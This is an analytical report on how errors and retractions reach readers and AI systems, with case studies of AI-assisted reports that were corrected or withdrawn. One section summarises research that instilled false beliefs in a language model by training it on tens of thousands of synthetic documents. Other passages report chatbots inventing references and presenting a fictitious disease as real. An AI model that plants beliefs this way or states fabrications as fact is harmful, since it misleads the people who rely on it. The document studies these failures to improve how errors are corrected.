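> This report said the filter cut diarrhoea cases by 30%. A journal has retracted the trial behind that figure. The best remaining estimate, from another country, is 15%. For anyone who used our figures, the number of cases prevented falls from 3,000 to 1,500, and the cost per case rises from $67 to $133.

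The last two sentences matter most, because the official may remember the retraction but forget that the budget depended on the retracted figure. If the company has no replacement figure, it should tell readers to stop using the old one and name the decisions that figure could affect. Evidence is mixed on whether an alternative explanation works better than a plain correction, but adding one takes little effort.

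The laboratory experiments are less useful for deciding where to put a correction notice, because participants in the warehouse study had to read every message, while readers of a long report can skip a corrected sentence. The notice should therefore appear at the top of the report as well as beside the sentence. The company should also send it out quickly, since corrections are less effective when they come late.

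A notice that is easy to forward could also reach people the company cannot identify. In their last experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a mock social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after the conversation. When the chatbot had argued against the theory, the share of people willing to publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share willing to publish one against it rose by 22. This result may not apply to telling a colleague about an error that affects their budget. But people who had changed their minds were often willing to say so, and a short notice with a link would make that easier for someone who had passed on the report.

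## Do corrections reach AI systems?

A correction can reach an AI model through its training data or through documents it retrieves when someone asks a question. Separate tests are needed for whether the model trained on the correction, whether it retained it, and whether it can retrieve it. A model may have trained on a retraction notice without connecting it to the paper, or may find the notice by searching the web despite having retained nothing about the retraction.

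### Uncorrected text in training data

In October 2026, Gracia searched four public training datasets for errors that an official body had already corrected. The scientific collection peS2o contained roughly 12,200 retracted papers, about a third of those Gracia looked for and nearly half of those in health and biology. Journals had retracted all of these papers before December 2022, and peS2o came out in 2023, so its builders could have looked up the retractions. In a sample of 145 papers, 79% had no mention of the retraction.

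Corrections were even scarcer in the dataset of EU laws, where 95.5% of the passages that Gracia could test still had the faulty wording. The EU corrects a law by publishing a corrigendum, a notice of which words should replace the printed ones. Gracia checked 337,204 of the dataset's documents for corrigenda and found none. The EU also publishes consolidated versions of its laws that include the corrections, but the dataset contains the laws as first published.

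Some of these errors matter much more than others. In a random sample of 100 corrections, 46 changed a provision's meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope (who or what the rule covers). Scope is the most debatable category, and excluding it leaves only 20. One error is in the Italian text of a directive on company reporting, which refers to companies with an average of exactly 500 employees instead of more than 500. Read literally, it would exempt a company with 800.

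Gracia also looked for corrected errors in internet standards, the documents that specify how computers should communicate. A sample of the web dataset FineWeb still contained 60 of 2,321 such errors, and the corrected wording appeared on a later page for only two of the 60. The count of 60 depends heavily on how corrections are dated. Gracia used the date someone first reported each error, and using the date its entry was last updated reduces the count to two.

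The study has other weaknesses besides Gracia's commercial interest in the measuring software. The only person who reviewed the AI model Claude's readings was a law student, who checked the legal examples and a few model answers. Six of Gracia's own accuracy checks failed. The rule for finding faulty legal passages got only 24 of 30 test cases right, so Gracia changed it. The new rule, on which the 95.5% figure depends, got 30 of 30 right on a fresh sample. However, Gracia wrote down the plan for each step before running it, reported the failures and published the data, so other people can repeat the counts.

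### Do models repeat the uncorrected version?

A faulty passage in a dataset does harm only if models learn it. Gracia asked five open models 59 questions about serious errors that had been corrected, without giving them any documents. The models committed to either the faulty or the corrected version in 127 of their 295 answers, and 57 of these (45%) matched the faulty one. Almost all the other answers matched neither version, and only one stated that the model did not know.

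The 45% does not show that the models had learned the errors. A model guessing between the two versions would be wrong about half the time, which is within the figure's 95% confidence interval of 31% to 60%. Gracia also asked no questions about passages that had never needed correction, so there is no normal error rate for comparison. The models did somewhat better on corrections that did not concern scope, with 32% of committed answers faulty, compared with 53% for scope. On a few questions, all five models made the same mistake. For example, when asked about a rule on plastics that touch food, they answered that a certain test was not mandatory, as in the faulty text, although the corrected text requires it.

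In another test, Gracia looked for a direct link between the dataset and what a model learns by comparing a legal language model, trained on a collection that includes the EU dataset, with the general model it was built from. If the faulty passages had shaped the legal model, it should have favored the faulty wording more than the general model did. Across 1,602 pairs of passages, the legal model assigned a higher probability to the faulty wording in 53.0% of pairs, compared with 54.6% for the general model, a difference that chance could explain. Gracia had predicted that the legal model's figure would be at least five percentage points higher than the general model's.

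A dataset can therefore contain many uncorrected errors without visibly changing a model trained on it, at least when each error is a few words in a long document. The model tested was small and of an older type, and larger models memorise more. Still, cleaning a dataset may not fix a particular wrong answer, and that answer may not have come from that dataset.

### What models remember about retractions

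In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) chose 217 papers that had attracted heavy attention in the news, on Wikipedia and on social media. Journals had retracted most of them, and the rest had been corrected, replaced or publicly questioned. The researchers gave ChatGPT 4o-mini each paper's title and abstract 30 times and asked it to rate the research from one to four stars, the scale that British universities use.

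None of the 6,510 resulting reports mentioned a retraction or any other relevant problem. About 73% of the papers averaged three stars (internationally excellent) or more. The model's training cutoff of October 2023 explains little of this, because serious concerns surfaced after that date for only eight of the papers.

The request did not mention retractions, so the model might have omitted some that it could have identified. Thelwall and colleagues therefore tested the findings themselves. They took 61 claims from retracted papers, such as "Green coffee extract reduces obesity", and asked ChatGPT ten times whether each was true. About two-thirds of the answers were at least partly positive, and 1% stated that the claim was false. For example, ChatGPT endorsed a claim about a supposed early species of cheetah known only from a forged fossil, although the journal had retracted the paper in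 2012.

Not every positive answer was wrong, because a claim can be true even if the paper behind it was unreliable. ChatGPT was also more careful about some health claims, consistently casting doubt on five of the 61, including three about Covid-19 (on ivermectin, face masks and vaccination). Those three subjects received a great deal of public debunking, which most retracted papers never get.

In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall then gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 of the same well-known papers, all retracted before October 2023, and asked directly whether the journal had retracted each one. The models could not search the web.

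| Model | Retractions recognised, out of 161 |
|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 29 (18%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 (16%) |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 (12%) |

The models had evidently learned of some retractions in training. All three recognised the same 14, while independent guessing at these rates would have produced about one such case in two tests. But when they gave details of a retraction, the details were usually wrong. Gemma correctly identified the retraction of a paper on superconductivity but attributed it partly to "data fabrication", which the journal's notice does not mention. When the models answered that a paper was in good standing, they often explained that nothing in the title or abstract indicated a retraction. They had apparently relied on that text and not on what they had learned in training.

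The models rarely made the opposite mistake of reporting a retraction that had not happened. Thelwall asked them the same question about 34,070 papers, nearly all of them in good standing. With the full text, the models gave 55 false reports of retraction, or 0.11% of the usable answers. With only the title and abstract, they gave 28, or about 0.06%. Nearly half of the full-text replies were unusable because the model gave no answer or did not follow the required format.

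Even at this low rate, most of the retractions a model reports could be false, because retracted papers are rare. Suppose someone asks one of these models about 100,000 papers, of which 200 have been retracted. That is one in 500, roughly the rate Chauhan expects among ordinary citations. At the average rates in Thelwall's title-and-abstract tests, the model would recognise about 30 of the 200 and wrongly report nearly 60 sound papers as retracted, so about two in three of its reports would be false. The true share of false reports could be higher, since most retractions are less famous than the ones Thelwall used.

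A false report of a retraction can also look convincing. One model wrote a complete retraction notice for a sound mathematics paper. The notice named a journal, listed three earlier works the paper had supposedly copied and ended with the editor's signature. A tool that relied on a model's memory to identify retractions would miss most of the real ones and occasionally defame an author with a false one.

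### Nine AI tools and 15 retracted articles

A tool that can search depends less on what it learned in training. Labenbacher and colleagues (2026) compared free tools using 15 retracted articles: the ten most cited in Retraction Watch's list and five that journals had retracted shortly before the test. For each article, the researchers asked every tool for an overview of the subject, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the article, then asked two questions about the retraction. They asked every question twice, between June and September 2025.

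| Tool | Articles with all five answers right, out of 15 | Articles that an overview or list used without a warning, out of 15 | Ratings that changed on repetition, out of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 7 |
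| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 19 |

The last three tools are the ones designed for research. Labenbacher and colleagues tested a tenth tool, OpenEvidence, separately because it covers only medicine. It answered every question correctly for 2 of 13 articles.

The gap between the general chatbots and the research tools is large, but the order within each group means little, since ChatGPT 5 and Claude differ by only one article out of 15. The scoring was strict about wording, and an answer that called an article "controversial" or "heavily criticized" without stating that the journal had retracted it counted as wrong. Scoring was lenient for the overviews, where a tool passed whenever it left the article out, even if it had failed to find it.

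Inconsistent answers can also mislead users. In a quarter of cases, Consensus gave one right answer and one wrong answer when asked the same question twice. A user who sees a warning may conclude that the tool checks for retractions, even though a colleague who asks the same question may get none.

MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) gives the full results of the June 2025 test in which Consensus cited 18 retracted papers. The questions were based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. Elicit used 5 of the papers in its answers, Perplexity 11 and Ai2 ScholarQA 17, also without mentioning the retractions. The maker of Ai2 ScholarQA said that the tool did not filter out retracted papers. The number of retracted papers that Consensus cited fell sharply within about two months. Other changes to the tool may have contributed, but the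 size and speed of the drop suggest that status metadata works quickly when a tool uses it.

In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots to name the study behind each of 93 conclusions, all taken from retracted papers on stem cells. A good answer would identify the paper and mention the retraction. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted papers and noted the retraction in 46 or 47 of them (the article gives both numbers). Grok 3 used retracted papers in 69 answers, according to the article's table, and noted the retraction in 32.

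DeepSeek-V3 invented a reference in 82 of its 93 answers, and did the same for all 20 questions about papers in good standing. But it relied on a retracted paper only once, so it would do very well on a measure such as Chauhan's score. A test that counts only retracted citations would have ranked it the safest of the three.

### Famous retractions and quiet ones

Research agents that search the open web did best in Tay's tests. Tay tested the tools on two papers from 2020. One, on mentorship in science, had drawn wide criticism before its retraction. The other was retracted in 2021 after a reader noticed errors in the analysis. The only public discussion of it was a Retraction Watch post and a PubPeer comment that linked to the post.

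OpenAI's and Gemini's deep research agents mentioned both retractions. Ai2 Scholar QA flagged the famous paper, apparently because later articles discussed it, but summarised the lesser-known one without a warning. Elicit also flagged the famous paper but could not find the other. SciSpace returned the lesser-known paper only after Tay filtered the search by year and journal. Tay suspects that some tools rank retracted papers so low that they seldom appear, and that the famous paper still appeared because it was heavily cited.

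Even for the paper whose retraction got little attention, the agents that noticed the retraction found the Retraction Watch post. An AI-written report with a false claim will rarely get news coverage, so these successes are weak evidence that an agent would notice its withdrawal. The publisher would have to post its own notice where a search could reach it, and the agent would have to find it.

Tay's tests used only two papers, and all the tools in these comparisons have changed since 2025. Thelwall acknowledges in The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles* that researchers could repeat the ChatGPT study with more powerful models. Current agents search more often and read more pages, so their failure rates are probably lower. The old rates are more useful for identifying the situations in which tools tend to fail. A tool that searches a closed index depends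 on that index's retraction data, and a model that doesn't search at all depends on what it learned in training, which includes very little about retractions.

### The disease that nobody has

Bixonimania, an invented eye condition, shows all of these routes in one case. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made it up with her team to test whether AI systems would treat it as real. It supposedly gives people who spend too long at a screen sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids. The team posted two fake preprints about it in 2024. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*, it was painfully obvious that the information was wrong.

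Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity presented the made-up disease bixonimania as real, Futurism reports. As late as 2025, several popular chatbots might have told a user who described the symptoms about it, according to Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. Users could therefore learn of the disease from a chatbot without having heard its name.

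A peer-reviewed journal then published a paper that cited one of the fake preprints. In 2026, *Nature* contacted the journal, which promptly retracted the paper. In its notice, the journal identified three irrelevant references, including one to "a fictitious disease". The preprints were also removed that year, about two years after the team posted them.

In 2026, ChatGPT first described bixonimania to *Nature* as "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label". A few days later, it answered that the disease was real. OpenAI told the magazine that its technology had become better at providing safe and accurate medical information.

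Companies do not usually retrain a model within a few days, so the reversal probably came from chance, the wording of the question or whether ChatGPT searched the web that time. Labenbacher and colleagues recorded similar changes in answers. A single correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a correction has reached a system, and asking the question many times is a better test.

Models that can search have probably stopped repeating the claim, because a search for the name brings up several magazine articles about the hoax. That would be due more to the press coverage than to the retraction, since the articles name the disease, explain that it is fictitious and appear on widely read sites, while the journal's notice concerns one paper that cited it. A model that answers from memory may still repeat the claim if its training data ended before the 2026 articles, because it may have seen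 the preprints and nothing that contradicts them.

### Training on text marked as false

Developers could keep fake preprints and retracted papers in the training data with warnings attached, hoping that the model learns not to treat their claims as true. Whether this works depends on what a model learns from a document that contains both a claim and a warning against it.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied how to make a model believe something false. For each of 24 false claims, they had an AI system write about 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook chapters, that treated the claim as true. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture, one claim at a time. They compared this method with stating the claim in a prompt and with directly editing the model's weights.

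Models trained on false claims, such as that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, generally answered as if the claims were true. The researchers tested this indirectly, for example by asking for smart oven code or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. The models mostly kept to the claims even when a prompt warned that their training had included something false and told them to reason from first principles. They often argued back when another model pointed out contradictions in a debate.

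A convincing prompt also made the model use a claim, but the model tended to drop the claim when challenged. Editing the weights performed poorly throughout. It often changed one consequence of the claim but not the others, as in Cohen and colleagues' earlier tests of related facts.

Slocum and colleagues also tried adding disclaimers to the training documents. These reduced belief only in the most far-fetched claims, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. The model already had strong reasons to reject such claims. Training on the documents instilled plausible claims despite the disclaimers.

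This is a problem for labelling, because most retracted findings are plausible. They passed peer review, and a model's general knowledge would not contradict a wrong figure from one drug trial. If the result applies to ordinary training, a "retracted" label would help most with claims the model would have treated as unlikely anyway.

This finding may not apply directly to retractions. Tens of thousands of documents supporting one claim give a model far more exposure to it than a single retracted paper would, and the researchers trained an existing model further instead of training one from scratch. A real retraction notice also often explains what went wrong, which might teach a model more than a bare warning. If a claim appears only a few times in the data, a model might learn neither the claim nor its label, as Gracia's legal comparison suggests.

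How often each side of a conflict appears may matter more. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that models resolve conflicts in their training data in favour of claims that appear more often or sources that look trustworthy. A retraction notice should look as trustworthy as the paper, since both come from the same journal, but the paper's finding appears far more often. Hsiao and Schneider found that most later articles citing a retracted paper don't mention the retraction. Each of these articles adds another copy of the finding, which would stay unmarked if only the paper itself were labelled.

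The same method could also teach a model a correction, if a developer wrote many documents that state the corrected claim and trained the model on them. This kind of training works best on plausible claims, and true corrections are usually plausible. But at 40,000 documents per claim, correcting one finding from each of the retracted papers in peS2o would take nearly 500 million documents. Fewer documents per claim might be enough, but the effort would still make sense only for errors that many people ask about.

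Beliefs instilled in this way were not always consistent. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, yet could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Similarly, people in the warehouse fire experiments remembered the correction and still blamed the gas cylinders. Asking a model whether a claim is false can give a different result from setting it a task that implicitly depends on the claim, so a test of whether a correction has worked should include both.

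### Why a label works better in the prompt

Gracia showed the same five models the faulty and corrected versions of each of the 59 passages and asked which one applied. With no further information, they chose the corrected version 53% of the time. Naming the law and the location of the passage made no difference. Models do much better when they are shown the label.

The four larger models had mostly been choosing by position. They picked the second passage in 82% to 95% of cases and usually changed their answer when Gracia swapped the order. When given each version's date and a label showing which one came from a corrigendum, they chose the corrected version 99% to 100% of the time, in either order. The smallest model, Mistral 7B, chose it only 65% of the time.

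This was an easy test, since the prompt explained that one version came from a corrigendum and the label showed which. But it shows that the models failed without labels because they lacked the information about which version applied, not because they couldn't use it.

Thelwall's studies include two accidental tests of the same kind. In one, the researchers mistakenly submitted two retraction notices in place of abstracts for ChatGPT to rate. ChatGPT gave them average ratings of 1.01 and 1.13 stars, while most of the other papers received three or more. In the later study, three of the thousands of supposedly sound papers turned out to have "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles. When given the full text, the three models recognised the retraction in eight of nine answers, compared with well under a fifth of answers for famous retracted papers without the label.

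A label in the prompt can still fail, as it did with the stamped PDF that Tay uploaded. Either the software that converts PDFs into text lost the stamp, or the models received it but did not treat it as relevant to a summary. In Gracia's and Thelwall's tests, the label was plain text and was relevant to most of the tasks. Developers should therefore put the paper's status in the text and instruct the model to report it, whatever the user asks for.

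A retraction label is harder for a model to use in training data than in a prompt. In a prompt, the model reads the warning and the claim together, just before it answers. In training, it may read them once, among millions of other documents. Users later ask about the claim without mentioning the paper, for example by asking whether clay filters reduce diarrhoea by 30%. To answer correctly from memory, the model would have to connect that figure to Trial A and Trial A to its retraction. Thelwall's results suggest that models seldom make the second connection, even when given the paper's title and abstract.

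A retraction label in training data is also hard to undo. If a journal reinstates the paper, a search tool can remove the warning the same day, but a trained model keeps it.

Slocum and colleagues tested disclaimers only on documents written to persuade. To test retraction labels directly, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same retracted papers, including a label and the reason for retraction in only one copy's training data. They could then ask both copies about the findings without naming the papers, and give them tasks that depend on those findings. The training data would also need to include sound papers that cite the retracted ones, since most models will be exposed to the claims through such papers.

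## Who should act, and when to flag, correct or withdraw

An AI-written report usually has no editor to decide what happens to it. The lab that built the AI system, the user who published the report or acted on it, and the site that hosts it can each argue that someone else should deal with its errors. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 show who acted in practice. In two of them, people wrote most of the text and used AI for only part of the work, but these cases raised the same question of who should correct the errors.

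### An energy report withdrawn after eight days

On 29 June 2026 the University of Hawaiʻi Economic Research Organization (UHERO) published a report on its website by the economist Michael Roberts and the doctoral student Ethan Hartley. They concluded that the island of Oʻahu needed no new power plants because large solar farms would be cheaper. The governor, who supported a plan for a gas plant, called the report "baloney".

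Hawaiian Electric, a utility with its own power plant project, objected more specifically that the report's solar prices dated from 2018. Honolulu Civil Beat (2026) reports that Roberts had put the price at 8 to 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, while the current price was 21 to 23 cents.

Roberts published a correction within days, thanked the utility and wrote that the overall findings had not changed. But the correction introduced a bigger mistake by describing contract prices for mainland solar farms with storage as "flat to falling" between 2018 and 2024, when they had doubled. An AI assistant had wrongly summarised a Berkeley Lab study, according to Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *UHERO fellow admits error in energy report came from AI* (2026), and Roberts had not checked the summary because it looked right. He then audited the whole report and found more errors, including one that inflated the cost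 of the gas project. He withdrew the report on 7 July.

Eight days is fast, but the official notice gave little detail. University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa's *Faculty author temporarily withdraws UHERO report on Hawaiʻi's electricity future* (2026) announced that Roberts would correct "identified errors", but did not list them or mention AI. Roberts listed them in a separate statement the next day. Someone who found only the university's notice could not tell which figures to stop using.

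The warning did reach one downstream document, the Hawaiʻi State Energy Office's *HSEO Issue Brief*, which reviews the report. The office put a note about the withdrawal at the top and advised against relying on the report for major planning decisions. The office belongs to a state government whose governor wants the gas plant, so its criticism is not neutral, but readers need to know that the report was withdrawn whatever they think of the criticism.

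Roberts still expects the revised report to find that solar is cheapest. He has now audited the report and may be right, but he gave a similar assurance with the first correction, before he knew about most of the errors.

### Deloitte's report and its two replacements

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review an IT system that automates penalties for people on welfare. On 1 July 2025, three days before Deloitte delivered the final report, an official sent the firm 12 corrections to the report's footnotes and page numbers. Nine were about broken links, and none were about whether a cited work existed.

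Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, told the media that the report was "full of fabricated references", according to Fortune (2025). On 22 August a journalist sent the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations examples, including two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. Five days later the journalist asked about a quotation from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order. Emails the department released show that the order had no such paragraphs.

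The released documents also include a check of the report's first 44 footnotes. The checker marked 13 of 45 entries "review required". Some of the works could not be found, while other entries had only a wrong date or a misspelt name.

Deloitte explained the cause in a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance released. At the end of the project, staff had AI tools complete the draft citations in the right style, using the list of sources, and write a shorter summary of the court case. Deloitte described both jobs as "publishing related tasks". Staff reviewed the output but caught only some of the errors. The last reference check in a report therefore needs to come after the last AI step, even if that step was only meant to tidy the text.

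The firm also wrote that it had told the employment department what caused the errors. The department replied that Deloitte had apologised but had never attributed the errors to AI. As in Hawaii, the correction had introduced a new error. Deloitte withdrew its statement on 12 September, according to HRD's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations posted a corrected version of its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) on 3 October, six weeks after the journalist's questions. It had asked Deloitte for a statement of the corrections to publish alongside it. In letters the department later released, Deloitte listed changes to the citations, the court summary and the wording. Deloitte also sent a copy with every revision marked, under the subject line "Not for distribution". The department gave the public a single sentence on the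 report's web page, which mentioned "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes" but not the rewritten account of the court case.

Karp (2025), in *Deloitte AI Scandal*, reports that the revised version contained new citation errors, and that two academics doubted whether their work was relevant to the passages that now cited it. Rudge pointed out that Deloitte had in places replaced one invented reference with five or more real ones. If the firm had to look for evidence after removing the invented reference, the claim was probably never based on any. On 3 February 2026 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations replaced the report again "to address identified corrections", but did not list them on the page.

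Deloitte refunded A$97,587, and its chief executive apologised by letter on 14 October. In the letter, Deloitte (2025) accepted that staff had not followed appropriate review processes. The firm has always maintained that the errors did not affect its findings, and it repeats this in a note in the corrected companion document, *Statement of Assurance* (2025). This claim is plausible for the technical findings, which came from examining the system's code, so an invented law book would not affect them. It is less convincing for the passages on welfare law, where the references were the evidence.

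### OpenAI's claims about mathematics

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, credited GPT-5 in a post with solutions to ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and with progress on another eleven. Thomas Bloom, whose online catalogue lists the Erdős problems, objected that "open" in the catalogue meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*. Weil's post was deleted, and OpenAI researchers deleted or revised other posts and acknowledged the mistake.

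The error was the claim that GPT-5 had solved the problems itself. The mathematics in those papers was not in question, and the search results were still useful to anyone working on the problems. Deleting the post stopped new readers from seeing the claim, but it also removed the obvious place where earlier readers might have found a correction.

OpenAI handled a later error better. In February 2026, it published attempts at all ten research-level problems in First Proof, a challenge set by mathematicians. After feedback from experts, the company judged at least five of its proofs likely to be correct, changed its mind about one it had been confident in, and kept several others under review, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. Because each proof had its own status, readers could drop the failed one without doubting the rest.

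| Case | Who found the first error | Time to correct it | What changed | Who learned of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii energy report | Hawaiian Electric | A few days to a faulty correction, eight days to withdrawal | The author withdrew the report for revision | The public, though the details came a day later |
| Deloitte report | Chris Rudge | Six weeks from the journalist's questions to the first replacement, over five months to the second | Citations, a court summary and wording | The client received a full list, the public one sentence |
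| Erdős problems | Thomas Bloom | Days | OpenAI staff deleted or revised posts | People who saw the later posts |
| First Proof | Outside experts | Within the same month | One proof went from likely correct to incorrect | Readers of OpenAI's update |

Outsiders found the first error in every case, and none of them had been hired to check the work. This partly reflects which cases become public, since a company that catches its own mistake first may fix it quietly. A publisher that wants outside help finding errors should print a contact address on the report and have someone read the messages.

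### The lab, the user and the host

Suppose the AI assistant that misread the Berkeley Lab study gave the same wrong summary to 500 other people. Roberts could correct only his own report, and each of the others would have to find the mistake alone. No user sees enough reports to notice that the error is repeated, but the lab that runs the assistant could search its records for the summary and warn everyone who received it. The lab could also fix the cause, such as a fault in how the system reads tables.

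But a lab often cannot see the reports either. Deloitte's AI tool, MyAssist, ran OpenAI's models inside a private cloud that kept questions and answers confidential, so OpenAI probably had no record of MyAssist's citations. In that arrangement, the customer is the one who can look for repeated errors. Deloitte could have searched for other reports whose citations staff had completed in the same way. Australia's finance department took the cruder approach of asking other departments whether they had concerns about Deloitte, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

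A lab also doesn't know what happened to a report after delivery. The user may have deleted the false sentence, or used it in a budget sent to a minister. Only the user knows who has a copy and which decisions relied on it. The user also chose whether to check the report before putting their name on it. These are strong reasons to hold the user responsible, especially a paid professional. Deloitte, for example, charged for expert advice, and its own training required staff to compare AI output with the sources.

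The user is also the person with the most to lose from admitting an error. Roberts and Deloitte both said early on that their findings were unaffected, and both later had to correct more than they had first acknowledged. Some users cannot judge the problem at all, which is why they asked an AI system. Others stop responding, as happened with the retracted meta-analysis on ChatGPT in education.

The host controls the page that the public sees, so it can act without an admission from anybody. It can post a flag in minutes while others argue over the cause. But it may not understand the report. Carl Bonham, UHERO's director, told Hawaiʻi Public Radio that there was a tendency to rely on the care faculty members bring to a subject, and that this was not enough for much of UHERO's work. A host that gives in to every complaint would also let the loudest critics control what it publishes. The Hawaii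 report's critics included a utility and a governor who both wanted new power plants. But the utility was right about the solar prices, so a host should judge a complaint by its evidence, not by who sent it.

These arguments support different duties, which can be divided among several parties. Whoever released the report under their own name should investigate, decide on the response and pay for it. The host should post the flag and keep it up until the matter is settled. If the publisher doesn't reply within, say, two weeks, the host should make the decision itself. The lab should look for the same error in other reports and warn the users who received them. When a lab publishes its own system's work, it has all of these duties. That made correction simpler for First Proof and for the October 2026 manuscripts, whose changes OpenAI listed in a public history file.

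### Reports with no public page

Most of this depends on having somewhere to post a notice. Suppose a consultant asks a deep research assistant for a market study and emails the PDF to three clients. The lab that runs the assistant can reach the consultant through their account, but it doesn't know the clients exist. The clients may not know that an AI system wrote the study.

To send the consultant a correction when a source proves unreliable, the lab would have to save each report's sources and the sentences each one supports. It would also have to record which version of its system produced the report, so that it could warn users about faults in that version.

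The lab could reach the clients by printing a link on every page of the report. The link would open a status page that shows only whether the report is current, corrected or withdrawn, so a stranger who found it would learn nothing about the report's contents. Few people will click the link, since readers seldom look up a document twice, but software could check the status page each time somebody opens the file or gives it to another AI system.

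The drawback is that the lab keeps a record of what people wanted to know. A list of sources can reveal an illness, a lawsuit or a planned takeover, even without the text of the report. Courts can demand such records. In 2025 a US court made OpenAI preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case. An alert can also expose someone, for example if it arrives in a shared inbox with the name of a disease in the subject line.

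A lab can reduce these risks by storing identifiers instead of text, deleting the record whenever the user deletes the report, and sending alerts that don't name the topic. A more private design would leave the record with the user. The lab would publish a list of discredited sources and known faults, and a program on the user's computer would compare it with saved reports. The lab would learn nothing about the user's reports, but it also couldn't tell whether anyone had received the warning. For most people, an alert service they can switch on when they order a report seems a reasonable compromise. Businesses that run a model in their own cloud would have to keep the record themselves.

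No large lab is publicly known to send users corrections to past reports. Elicit's updates come closest, but they repeat the research on a schedule rather than in response to a known error. Labs can contact people affected by a failure, as OpenAI did in March 2023 when it notified ChatGPT subscribers whose payment details a software bug might have exposed. Many countries' laws require companies to warn people about leaked personal data, but a company usually has no such duty after giving someone a false figure about solar prices.

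### The right to rectification

When a false claim is about a person, Article 16 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets that person require the "controller" to correct the inaccurate personal data. The controller is whoever decides why and how to use the data. They normally have a month to respond, with up to two more months for complex requests.

Under other articles of the same law, a person who disputes a fact can ask the controller to restrict its use of the data while it checks, which serves as a flag. The controller must then tell everyone it disclosed the data to about any correction, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the same rule applied to research claims, Deloitte would have had to write to every organisation it had sent the report to.

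The right covers only information about identifiable living people, so nobody could use it to correct a wrong price for solar power. It may cover an invented reference, because crediting a scholar with a book she never wrote is a false statement about her. Henrik Enghoff in Copenhagen might have had such a claim over the millipede preprint. But EU countries can make exceptions for academic and journalistic writing, which would limit the use of this right against published papers.

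The Vienna-based privacy group noyb has tested the right against ChatGPT. Its first complaint, filed in Austria in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth the chatbot kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could only filter answers, which would also have blocked other information about the person.

In March 2025 noyb filed a complaint in Norway on behalf of a man who had asked ChatGPT about himself. It falsely said he had murdered two of his sons, alongside true details such as his home town. By the time noyb complained, ChatGPT searched the web for such questions and no longer repeated the story. noyb argued that the false story might still be in the model, and asked the regulator to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust the model.

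Regulators have disagreed about whether a language model itself contains anything to correct. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a model doesn't store personal data, so people can exercise their rights only over a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Later that year, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, concluded that whether a model contains personal data varies from model to model. In practice, a lab can do far more to correct a chatbot's answers than to correct the model. Tests of editing and unlearning suggest that a lab could not reliably show that it had removed a false claim from the weights, but it can retrieve a corrected fact and test whether the chatbot states it.

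### How to choose a response

A flag is appropriate when a doubt about a report is credible but unresolved. A correction is appropriate when the report contains an error but its main conclusions still hold. Withdrawal is appropriate when the main conclusions fail or there are too many errors to isolate. The table sets out these criteria as a procedure and distinguishes the parts based on evidence from those based on judgment.

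| Step | Evidence | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Flag any specific, checkable objection that nobody can settle within a day | Notices that come years late seem to change little | The limit of one day |
| 2. Look for claims that depend on the doubtful one or share its cause | OpenAI's wrong sign spread to three manuscripts | How far to search |
| 3. Delete the doubtful claim and ask somebody other than the author whether the main conclusions still follow | Roberts and Deloitte both underestimated their errors at first | Which conclusions count as main ones |
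| 4. Check a random sample of the other claims | The arithmetic of sampling | How many errors are too many |
| 5. Correct the report if its conclusions survive and its errors can be isolated, and otherwise withdraw it | Readers struggled with partial retractions | The dividing line, which is close to COPE's |
| 6. Send users, hosts and databases the replacement for each wrong claim | Plain emails to authors led to few corrections | That replacements will work better, which nobody has tested |

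An objection is specific if it names a claim and gives evidence that others can check, such as a list of current solar prices. The word "baloney" alone would not qualify. The flag should carry a date by which the publisher will decide, because a permanent flag has the same effect as a withdrawal, without anyone having to justify it.

In step 3, it is important to delete the claim before looking for a new source. A publisher who starts by looking for a replacement will usually find something on the subject, as Deloitte seems to have done. Deleting the claim shows how much the report needs it. If new evidence turns up, the publisher can restore the claim in whatever form that evidence supports.

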